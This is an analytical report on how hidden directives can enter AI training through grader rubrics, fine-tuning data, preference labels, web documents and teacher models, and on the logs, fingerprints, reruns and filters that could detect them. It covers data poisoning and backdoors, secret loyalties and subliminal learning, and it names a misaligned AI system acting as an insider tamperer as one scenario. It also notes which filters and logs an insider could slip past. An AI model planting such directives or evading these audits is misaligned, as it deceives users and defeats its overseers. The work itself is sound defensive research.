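The method's main limit is that the tester must guess whom the grader favours. Testing 50 candidate parties, companies and people at 3,600 pairs each would take 180,000 pairs. Scoring both answers under both prompts would take 720,000 gradings, which a developer could manage. The Scale AI experiment on medical questions needed about 320,000 for a single pass through its questions. Writing 180,000 well-matched pairs is much harder. Running 50 tests also produces false alarms. If the grader were unbiased in all 50, about two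 would exceed a threshold of two standard errors by chance. A threshold of three standard errors would still leave a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

*BiasScope* (2026) works towards detecting judges' biases automatically, and Wang and colleagues tried something similar on training logs. They gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but did not tell it which preference they had planted. The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for features that had become more common and estimated when the increase began. With its best underlying model, it found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read answers one step at a time missed three of the cases.

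A reviewer could use such an agent to choose which pairs to write. If a model mentioned Larkspur, its maker's storage service, in 10% of its answers about storage early in training and 60% later, the reviewer would next write pairs about Larkspur and a rival. Wang and colleagues tested only one stylistic preference at a time, so nobody knows how well the agent would spot a slight political slant across many topics. If the directive favoured one of the company's little-known suppliers, and neither the agent nor the reviewer noticed the name, every pair about political parties or Larkspur could show a gap of zero.

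## Proving that the reviewed criteria were the ones used

Suppose the cloud company gives a reviewer its rubric for product comparisons, which has three criteria and doesn't mention the company's services. The reviewer approves it. But for nine days in March, the copy that the training software read had an extra line, "mentions our services where relevant", which an engineer had added and then deleted. The reviewer's copy is genuine, but the model has still learned to name the company's storage service, because the reviewer read and tested a grader prompt without that line.

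Computer security has several methods for closing this gap. No published experiment seems to have tried them on graders, so the case for using them there is based on argument.

### Records to keep during training

An inventory lists every training run that contributed to the released model and every grader in each run, with its version, full prompt and dates. The reviewer should start from the released model and work backwards, so that the inventory covers earlier runs such as those for DeepSeek's specialist models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep signed records of every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters), along with its data sources, settings and test results. They don't mention graders, but a developer could store the grader prompts in the same record.

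A reviewer can test whether an inventory of graders is complete by counting scores. For instance, one pass through Scale AI's medical questions needs about 320,000 scores. If the declared graders produced only 310,000, an undeclared grader may have produced the other 10,000. A crashed job could also explain the shortfall, so the reviewer would check for that first.

The edit history should record who made each change to a grader prompt, when they made it, and who approved it. Requiring a second person's approval would stop the engineer in the March example only if the training software refused to run text that nobody else had approved. Under a written rule alone, the engineer could still change the working copy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring approval from several people when staff change datasets or data filters, or deploy a new model. They concede that many of their measures slow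 work down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

Recording who made each edit may soon be less useful, because AI agents increasingly do the editing. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an attacker inside an AI company would probably tell an automated AI researcher to instill the secret loyalty. The attacker's message would then be the only human contribution. If the same holds for rubrics, the edit history should include both the person's instruction to the agent and the change the agent made.

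A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and it can show which text ran. Changing one character of the text gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same one. The company calculates a fingerprint for each approved prompt. Each time a grader scores an answer, the software calculates the fingerprint of the prompt it is using and stores it with the score. In the March example, nine days of scores would have a fingerprint that matches no approved version.

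The question and answer in a grader prompt change every time, so the company would need to fingerprint the fixed instructions and the criteria separately. Where each question has its own rubric, there would be thousands of fingerprints, but a program can compare them in seconds. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this method is hard to apply to a model's parameters during training, because they change with every update. Most grader prompts stay the same for much longer, so they are easier to fingerprint, except in systems that rewrite their own criteria during training.

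The last record is a log of every score. Each entry needs the full answer, the fingerprint, the grader's version and settings, the score on each criterion and the total.

### Rerunning the grader on logged answers

An insider who can change the prompt may also be able to make the recording software store the approved prompt's fingerprint. The scores would still come from the altered prompt, so a reviewer can check for the change by recomputing some of them with the approved prompt.

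1. The company gives the reviewer a fingerprint of the whole log, so that nobody can change an entry afterwards.
2. The reviewer draws entries at random.
3. The reviewer runs the declared grader, with the declared prompt, on each of those answers.
4. The reviewer compares the new scores with the logged ones.

The first two steps have to happen in that order because a company that knew which entries the reviewer would draw could correct only those. The reviewer also has to control the rerun, because a company that had trained with an altered prompt could rerun that same prompt and reproduce its logged scores.

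Suppose altered criteria produced 1% of the scores and the reviewer can recognise every one of them. The chance that 300 random checks include at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so 300 checks work about as well on 320 million scores as on 320,000. If altered criteria produced only 0.1% of the scores, the reviewer would need about 3,000 checks, which would still take little compute. A matched-answer test requires the reviewer to guess whom the directive favours, but rerunning scores doesn't, because any mismatch between the log and the rerun is suspicious.

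Recognising an altered score is harder than this suggests, because an AI grader may give the same answer slightly different scores on different runs. The cloud company's added line lowered the neutral answer's score from 0.85 to about 0.77, so the rerun should come out 0.077 higher than the log. If the grader's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

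0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.071

A gap of 0.077 would therefore often occur by chance. If the reviewer flags only gaps larger than three standard deviations, each altered score has about a 3% chance of being flagged. The reviewer would then need about 10,700 checks for a 95% chance of flagging at least one altered score. Those checks would also produce about 29 false flags and about three genuine ones. Rerunning the grader ten times on each answer would help only a little, because the logged score would still come from a single run.

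Comparing averages takes far fewer answers if the reviewer knows which part of the log to check. Among neutral answers scored with the altered rubric, the average gap would reach three standard errors after eight answers. In a random sample of the whole log, those answers would make up 1% of the sample, the average gap would shrink to 0.00077, and the reviewer would need about 76,000 answers to reach the same threshold. An unexplained edit or a jump in product mentions could help the reviewer find the right subset. A gap in the averages can also have an innocent cause, such as a small update to the grader model that shifts every score.

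If the log holds the score on each criterion, the reviewer can recompute the total from the declared weights, a check that involves no randomness. The neutral answer's criterion scores give 0.85 under those weights, so a logged total of 0.77 would show that something else had entered the calculation. To hide this, an insider would have to falsify the criterion scores as well. The reviewer can't do this check when the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating, as in the version that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

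Fixing the grader's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, would remove some of the variation. Banerjee and Aarne point out that whole training runs aren't deterministic either, so an auditor who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They call for research on runs that can be repeated exactly. Recomputing scores takes far less work than repeating the training, but it requires the original grader. A company that rented its grader from another developer may find that the version no longer exists. If the model being trained does its own grading, as at DeepSeek, the company would have to keep copies of the model from throughout the run. Banerjee and Aarne expect a full record of every training step to create major storage bottlenecks, so a developer would probably save copies at intervals and accept approximate reruns.

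The most serious weakness is that the log may be incomplete. The reviewer samples only from the log, so if the altered grader wrote no entries, every check will pass no matter how many the reviewer makes. Counting the scores can reveal missing entries, but not a score that the training code changed after it was logged. To rule that out, the reviewer would need to see the code that runs between the grader and the model's update.

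### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

In May 2025, Grok began replying to posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in threads about subjects such as business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South Africa race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company said that the change broke its internal policies and bypassed its existing code review for prompts.

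xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It said it would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The altered text was a system prompt used in each Grok conversation, not a reward criterion, and nothing in xAI's statement suggests that anyone altered Grok's training. Users noticed the edit within about a day because it surfaced in unrelated conversations, and xAI could remove it by restoring the old text. A line added to a rubric would reach users only through a later version of the model, and deleting the line then would not undo its effect on that model.

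The incident is still useful evidence about internal controls, because one person was apparently able to bypass xAI's review process. The company gave the time of the edit to within minutes, so it evidently had some record of it, but it published neither the person's name nor the exact wording. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI also didn't explain how someone without authorisation had such extensive access, or why the change at first went unnoticed. The incident was the second of its kind in three months, after the February instruction about Musk and Trump.

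Around the time of the 14 May edit, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the edit had caused this. With a fuller edit history, anyone could have tested this by running Grok with and without the edited text.

xAI did publish the prompts. The GitHub page of xAI lists a public collection called grok-prompts, for the chat assistant and the bot on X. Outsiders have since been able to read some later edits word for word. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison linked on his blog to the public record of the edit. The new line told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier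 versions of Grok.

It is less clear whether the other controls worked. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan attributes Grok's frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025 to another unauthorised prompt change. "Unauthorised" is debatable, since xAI itself had told Grok that month to be "politically incorrect", according to the New York Times reconstruction. Chan also notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 describes no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt. The company may have had such measures and not mentioned them, but outsiders had no document to hold it to.

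### Tampering with training at ByteDance

TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's allegation that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, it said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. The company said the damage did not extend to official projects or other business.

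Wang and Jin, reporting for the news site SHINE, trace the allegation to an internal memo of 5 November 2024. ByteDance then sued in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern according to Insurance Journal (2024). These reports all give ByteDance's version and appeared before the court had heard the case.

If the allegations are true, someone in a junior post could interfere with training in two successive months. But the alleged motive was a grievance, and there is no sign that anyone wanted the model to favour a person or a product. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because the model's performance drops. A training run with a slanted rubric can look healthy, so nobody would have the same reason to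 investigate. A routine comparison of fingerprints might be the only way to catch an added line like the cloud company's.

### Lone insiders and senior leaders

An intern and a chief executive could both try to give a model a secret loyalty, but the same controls won't stop both of them.

A company can make it very difficult for an intern or engineer acting alone to use unreviewed criteria. The training software can reject unapproved prompts, a different team can hold the logs, and a colleague can review every change. Each of these controls depends on someone with more authority than the attacker wanting it to work.

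When the attacker runs the company, nobody inside it has that authority. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is mainly concerned with company leaders and state actors, and lists technical leads among those who can bypass monitoring. An executive could tell the team that holds the logs to make an exception, or appoint an approver who won't object. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, also considers attackers in different roles working together, such as a foreign power and an employee.

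Unlike an engineer, a chief executive who wants a line in a rubric will often have to ask someone else to put it there, and that person could refuse, keep a copy or tell a journalist. Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior researchers work directly on training, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. Chan suggests that developers state when employees may blow the whistle on serious violations of a model spec. A whistleblower's account would be much stronger if a fingerprint supported it. AI agents may weaken the protection that comes from needing a colleague's help, because a leader could give the instruction to an agent and no colleague would need to know.

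Since leaders can override internal controls, some of the evidence has to be outside their reach. A company could deposit the fingerprint of each grader prompt with an outside body on the day it first uses the prompt. Its leaders could not then give a reviewer a cleaner version a year later. They could still deposit a clean prompt and run a different one from the start, so the outside body would also need to recompute scores from the logs. Few companies would volunteer for that, and whether anyone could require it depends on the law.

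*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the prospect of detection deters attackers only if they also expect serious consequences. An exposed researcher could be fired, prosecuted or shut out of the industry, but a founder who controls the board has less to fear from the company itself.

### Tamper-proof logs and signed attestation

A log protects against insiders only if they can't rewrite it. Banerjee and Aarne list write-once storage, databases that use blockchain methods, and regular recalculation of the fingerprints as safeguards. With blockchain methods, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to hold a recent fingerprint.

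These proposals mainly concern training data, model parameters and the software that filters data. In a 2026 note that it calls rough, Forethought similarly asks companies to keep tamper-proof records of all training data, audit the trained model and prevent anyone from swapping it. The note's author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits. If so, even with perfect records of the criteria, an insider could replace the model trained on those criteria with one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints, which would let a reviewer confirm that the model in use came from the recorded run.

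Hardware-signed attestation addresses the problem of software that records the wrong text. A chip calculates the fingerprint of what the machine has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the machine's owner can't extract. Anyone can then check the signature using the chip maker's public key. Chan proposes this for system prompts, so that outsiders could verify that the prompt in use matches the published one. This would add a check that xAI's arrangement lacks, since publishing a prompt on GitHub doesn't prove that Grok uses it. Chan notes that attestation might make models slower to run, and that a developer may accept the slowdown only if it knows that others are doing the same.

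The same method could in principle cover grading. A grader running on an attested machine would return each score with a signature tying it to the model, the prompt and the answer. The training software would have to accept only signed scores, and it would need attestation too, or an insider could add unsigned ones. This is an inference from Chan's proposal, which concerns the prompts that models read in use.

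No developer appears to have applied either tamper-proof logging or attestation to its reward criteria. Fingerprints and a complete score log would be much easier to introduce. A company could start using them with its next training run, but couldn't add them to a finished one. If it had kept the answers but not the scores, a reviewer could run the declared grader on those answers but would have no original scores to compare the results with.

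## Where a directive can sit outside the rubric

If the cloud company's reviewers read every grader prompt, and the fingerprints in the score log match the approved versions, an engineer who wants the model to recommend the company's storage service can no longer add a line to the rubric. But the engineer might still be able to write a few thousand sample conversations that recommend it, or pick the questions the model trains on. One objection to rubric review is that it only moves the tampering to places where fewer people look. How much that matters depends on how much effort the other routes take and how often reviewers would catch someone using them.

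### Seven other inputs

| Input | How it could carry a directive | Trace it leaves | Review that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Many web pages praise the principal | The pages, with their addresses and dates | Searching the text for the principal and comparing sources |
| Fine-tuning examples | Sample replies favour the principal | The examples, and a record of who or what wrote them | Dataset monitoring, and reading the instructions given to any model that wrote them |
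| Preference labels | Annotators pick the answer that favours the principal | Each label's author and date | Blind relabelling of a sample |
| Training questions | Most questions suit the principal's product or policy | The mix of topics | Comparison with real users' questions |
| The grader's weights | The grader itself prefers the principal | A changed fingerprint, if someone swapped the model | Fingerprint checks and matched-answer tests |
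| A teacher model | Another model learns from a slanted model's outputs | A record of which model wrote the data | Auditing the teacher and its instructions |
| The system prompt | An instruction in the deployed product | The text itself | Reading it and confirming that the product uses it |

Researchers have measured detection mainly for fine-tuning examples and for the training questions paired with a tampered reward. The other suggestions in the last column are based on argument rather than measurement.

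The system prompt is the quickest place to check, since a reviewer can read it in minutes. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could swap in a system prompt containing the password for a backdoor that the model learned earlier. A reviewer should therefore ask about any phrase with no apparent purpose, and about any instruction that names a party or a product.

Someone could also change the grader's weights, the parameters it learned in training, without changing its prompt. Banerjee and Aarne say crude edits are easy to notice. Setting parameters to zero leaves visible zeros in the weights, and adding random noise makes the model's errors rise sharply compared with its saved checkpoints. They worry more about someone replacing the whole model, which would change its fingerprint.

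A fingerprint wouldn't help if the company's own staff had trained the grader on slanted examples, because the slanted grader would be the official one. Rerunning the grader to check the logged scores wouldn't help either, since it would give roughly the same scores again. A matched-answer test could still find the slant.

### How often screening caught an insider

The best evidence on insiders comes from *Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from LASR Labs, a London research programme. The study had not yet been peer reviewed. It considered an employee, or a misaligned AI system, with access to either the fine-tuning examples or the rewards. The insider's aim was to make Google's Gemma-3-12B fonder of turkeys (the birds) or of the United Kingdom, while hiding the tampering inside an ordinary training run that taught the model to give shorter answers.

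For the fine-tuning route, the researchers collected short answers from a model instructed to like the favoured subject, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject openly. For the reward route, they used 500 training questions and replaced some with questions that invited the model to talk about the subject. A grader then added a point for praise and subtracted one for criticism. The reward route worked once a quarter of the questions were planted, while the fine-tuning route needed about three quarters of the examples.

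Before training, the researchers ran three filters over the data. The first was an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, which looked for suspicious themes. The second flagged unusually frequent words, and the third flagged items that resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary data. As a control, they also removed 10% of the items at random. The table gives the share of planted items each method removed and, in brackets, the share of innocent items. The fine-tuning sets contained no innocent items.

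| Method | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Reward, turkeys | Reward, UK (new questions) | Reward, UK (existing questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| AI judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Similarity | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

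On fine-tuning data, the filters caught between 2% and 16% of the planted examples, about as good as removing examples at random. They did better against reward tampering, catching 6% to 68%, but the 68% came from a single case, in which the similarity filter would have found about 85 of the 125 planted questions about turkeys, with around four false alarms. The same filter found seven or eight of the 125 newly written questions about the UK.

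The difference is probably due to how common each subject is. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the ordinary data and the UK in 2.2%, so a cluster of questions about turkeys stands out more. A cloud company's training questions would presumably mention storage all the time, so extra ones about its own service would stand out less, as with the UK.

Removing the flagged items made no difference to the fine-tuning attacks. It weakened the reward attacks, but random removal weakened the UK attack about as much, and Draganov and colleagues could not rule out that the attacks had failed by chance. The filters did work better than random removal against the turkey attack.

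The filters also raised many false alarms on unfamiliar but legitimate data. On a set of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse, the word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of items, although it was set to flag 10% of innocent ones. The similarity filter flagged 13.6%. A reviewer would have to know what each dataset is for before treating a flag as evidence.

None of the filters checked the grader's instructions, which awarded a point for praising the favoured subject. Anyone who read them would have seen the directive at once. This is a reason to read grader prompts, though the researchers did not set out to make that case and did not test it. They used explicit instructions to stand in for a grader with hidden aims of its own, and the prompt for such a grader would not contain the directive.

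Lamerton and Roger's monitor did better on fine-tuning data, but the planted conversations it caught openly encouraged political violence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some planted preferences survive data screening. They recommend also checking the model's internals and auditing the model after training.

### Labels and questions

Preference labels can carry a directive even though they contain no text to read, only a choice between two answers. Draganov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that shifted a model's attitude to a subject by altering only the preference pairs about that subject, and another that made a model long-winded by altering a small percentage of scores. The company keeps most of this data internal, but Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders could influence it by getting a chatbot to give slanted answers and rating them thumbs-up.

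A reviewer can have new annotators label a sample of the pairs without seeing the original choices. Suppose they disagree with the originals on 25% of ordinary pairs and on 40% of 200 pairs about storage. The standard error for 200 pairs is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

so the extra 15 points are nearly five standard errors. If most of the disputed labels came from one annotator or one week, the reviewer would know where to ask next. New annotators might share the bias of the old ones, particularly if they work from the same instructions, as xAI's tutors did. The instructions therefore need reading as well.

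Training questions are harder to judge because each one can be harmless. The cloud company might train its model on 1,000 questions about storage, 900 of them from customers its own service suits best. An honest grader with an honest rubric would reward recommending the service in those 900 cases, and the model could learn to recommend it by habit. If the service is the best choice in only half of real customers' questions, a random sample of 100 training questions would be enough to show the imbalance, but reading the rubric would not reveal it. The imbalance might have an innocent cause, such as the company drawing the questions from its own support desk.

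### Documents from the open web

Outsiders can add text to pretraining data because developers collect much of it from public websites. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. An outsider can't be sure that a planted page will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

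The number of pages needed may be small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. No backdoor succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

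For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If the other documents were about as long, a reviewer would need to read roughly 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding a planted one. At a minute each, that would take about 31,000 hours. An automatic filter could do much better against gibberish, which looks strange, but favourable articles about a politician look like ordinary news.

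A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger doesn't promote anyone's politics or products. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This backdoor is somewhat closer to a directive because the model keeps writing sensibly. Still, neither experiment shows that 250 documents could make a model prefer a political party. Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers about China, but they used at least 6,400 documents. Later training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a directive planted early might fade before release.

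Reviewers can search for a particular principal more easily than for anything odd. They can pull every document that mentions the Harbour Party, group the documents by source and date, and look for a sudden run of similar articles. Banerjee and Aarne list finding the samples behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, but expect it to be easier than general filtering.

### Preferences that pass between models

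Developers often train a new model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. A preference can pass from teacher to student even when the text has nothing to do with it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers. The researchers keep only the numbers and fine-tune the student on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

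A reviewer would learn nothing from reading those lists, so subliminal learning is the best example for anyone who thinks rubric review leads people to hide tampering elsewhere. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and uses less compute. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when the system prompt in testing matched the one in training, and in at most 19.9% when it did not. Without fine-tuning, the rate was 8.9%.

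*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training students on a slanted teacher's worked maths solutions raised their chance of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 13.3 points for a Gemma model. Penalising students early in training for drifting from their starting point cut the average rise to 0.85 points and barely changed the gain in maths accuracy (22.2 points, against 23.0 without the penalty). Rewording the teacher's data reduced the effect less reliably.

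The developer can use this penalty without naming the unwanted preference, so it could guard against directives nobody has thought of. But most of the experiments were about animals, and one was about answering in French. An insider who controlled the training run could also switch the penalty off.

The directive is easiest to read in the teacher's instructions. In these experiments, the teacher's preference for cats or wolves came from a system prompt written in plain English. If a company kept the prompts behind all its model-written data, a reviewer could read them even when the data itself was only numbers. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data, but don't mention the prompts. If the teacher had instead acquired its preference in training, the reviewer would need the rubrics used to train the teacher.

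Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to recover the preference from the student's parameters without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the parameters change each time. A preference that the teacher adds to everything should cause a similar change in every case, whereas the skills vary from task to task. For each possible direction of change, they calculate

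inconsistency = variance across datasets / (mean across datasets)²

Suppose three datasets push the parameters by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in one direction, and by 2, 5 and 8 units in another. The inconsistency is about 0.007 for the first direction and 0.24 for the second. The first change is smaller but far steadier, so it is the better candidate for a hidden preference. The researchers then exaggerate the steadiest change and see what the model talks about. When they exaggerate it enough, the model brings up the favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

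The method returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden preference, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. They tested it on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model. They also argue that a preference carried by only some datasets is less of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. That is less reassuring for value directives, since a loyalty that appears only in conversations about one politician could still do harm. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) instead examine the parameter changes that the training data would cause. They found that these changes correlated with the preference they had given the teacher, which they regard as promising for auditing.

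### Does review only move the tampering?

A tamperer who can't use the rubric loses a convenient tool, because one line added there applies to every answer the grader scores. In the LASR study, planted examples with no open mention of the subject had to make up about 75% of the fine-tuning data. An earlier experiment that Draganov and colleagues cite made a model dwell on particular topics with about 5%. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tamperer who wants to stay hidden may have to plant much more data.

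*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a simple backdoor only has to link a trigger to a response, while a model with a broad loyalty must learn who its principal is, what that principal wants and how to help in situations the attacker never described. Teaching all this probably takes more planted data, which gives a filter more chances to catch some of it. It is less certain, according to the essay, that each planted item would look more suspicious, because innocent-looking text can also pass preferences to a model.

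The other routes may also require more people. An engineer who edits rubrics might lack access to the fine-tuning data and need a colleague's help, though at a small company one person may control everything. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data because they underestimate the risk from insiders, so an engineer who can't put a directive in the rubric might find it easier to put it in the fine-tuning data.

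The objection is strongest on detection. A slanted sentence in a rubric is there for anyone to read, whereas the LASR filters did no better than chance on slanted fine-tuning data. If review persuades every tamperer to switch from one to the other, the company could end up catching fewer of them. A simple model shows when that would happen. Let a be the chance that a colleague would have noticed the rubric edit without any formal review, b the chance that screening catches the tampering on the new route, and m the share of blocked tamperers who switch and succeed. If review stops every rubric edit, it reduces undetected tampering when

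m × (1 − b) < 1 − a

If nobody used to read the rubrics, a is 0, and review helps even if every tamperer switches, as long as b is above zero. To use invented figures, if colleagues already noticed 30% of bad edits and data screening catches 10%, review helps only when fewer than 78% switch and succeed. The objection is therefore weak for companies where nobody currently reads the rubrics. It matters more where engineers already read one another's edits, and those companies should improve their data screening when they introduce review.

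### Evidence that tampering has become more expensive

The most direct test would be to give two groups of security researchers the same goal, such as making a model favour one storage service, and the same access to a realistic training process. One group could edit the rubric freely, and the other would face rubric review. The organisers would record how many hours and people each group needed, how often it succeeded and how often the company's staff caught it. If the reviewed group took ten times as long or failed more often, review would have made the attack harder. If it switched to tampering with the fine-tuning data and finished just as quickly, the objection would be right. Banerjee and Aarne propose a related exercise in which private security companies try to poison leading developers' models, but it doesn't include this comparison.

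Researchers could also measure the smallest amount of planted data that produces a political or commercial preference, and how that amount changes with model size. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* treats this as a priority for research on secret loyalties. If a few hundred ordinary-looking documents were enough, keeping directives out of the rubric would achieve little. If it took hundreds of thousands, the tamperer would need more labour and more luck.

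Better filters raise that amount further. If a model must see N planted items and a filter removes a share t of them, the tamperer has to plant

N / (1 − t)

A filter that removed 68% of planted text, the LASR study's best result, would roughly triple the amount an attacker has to plant. Removing 16%, its best result on fine-tuning data, would add about a fifth. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of planted text from the training data of a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. An attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens instead of 287,000, but that is still only 0.00029% of the training text. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model far larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, and that the attacker can't learn what the filter misses, though an insider often could.

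An insider might also weaken the filter itself. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples and checking that the filter still removes them. A company could test its rubric reviewers the same way, by adding a slanted line to a practice copy and counting how many of them notice it. Repeating the test with a named product, a changed weight and a slanted set of examples would give a detection rate for each kind of edit. No published study includes these rates.

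## Who can demand to see the grading criteria

No American or European rule in force at the end of 2026 seems to give an outsider a clear right to read a developer's grader prompts. A government agency can ask for them as a customer, a regulator might obtain them in an investigation, and an evaluator may see them if the developer agrees.

| Rule or commitment | Who receives information | Does it reach grader prompts? | Position in December 2026 |
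|---|---|---|---|
| US order on ideological neutrality, with guidance to agencies | Agencies that buy a language model | Not by name, but an agency could ask | In force; the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless renewed |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Nobody directly | Only through a separate investigation | Apparently not adopted |
| Measure 7.1 of the EU's Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | No, it covers model specs | Applies to companies that signed the code |
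| Illinois's audit law | Auditors | Untested | Audits start in 2028 |
| Evaluators working inside AI companies | Organisations the companies chose | Possibly, where the agreement allows it | Began in October and November 2026 |

### What a government customer can ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Intention and disclosure therefore matter under the order, as they do in the definition of a hidden value directive. An undisclosed criterion favouring the Harbour Party would breach the order. The cloud company's "mentions our services where relevant" probably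 wouldn't, because it serves no ideology, although an agency might argue that it conflicts with the order's call for objectivity.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Every agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. A model card may summarise how the developer trained the model, but it is unlikely to include the rubrics.

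An agency that wants more assurance may ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and anything done during pretraining or later training that affects whether answers are factual. The last item comes closest to reward criteria. Chan thinks a developer's processes for keeping a model truthful could plausibly count, and a rubric for factual questions seems to qualify by the same reasoning. OMB gives these only as examples, so an agency could also ask for the grader prompts directly.

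The vendor could resist, because OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data. OMB's example is a model's weights, but a developer would probably argue that its rubrics are sensitive too. Many agencies buy through a reseller, which may never have seen the rubrics and would need the developer to agree to share them.

As a customer, an agency can decline to buy, and OMB wants contracts to let the agency terminate them if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to follow the guidance for them too.

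### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business conduct. As the law firm Reed Smith summarises the test, a material statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal on which the FTC sought comments in July, applies this test to AI. Consumers expect a model to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains it towards another goal may be deceiving them.

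The FTC announced the proposal as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives", but the law firm Steptoe describes its reasoning as covering any company that steers its model away from the objectives users set or reasonably expect. On that reading, a hidden preference for the developer's own storage service could also be deceptive. Another law firm, BCLP, says a clear disclaimer could avoid the problem.

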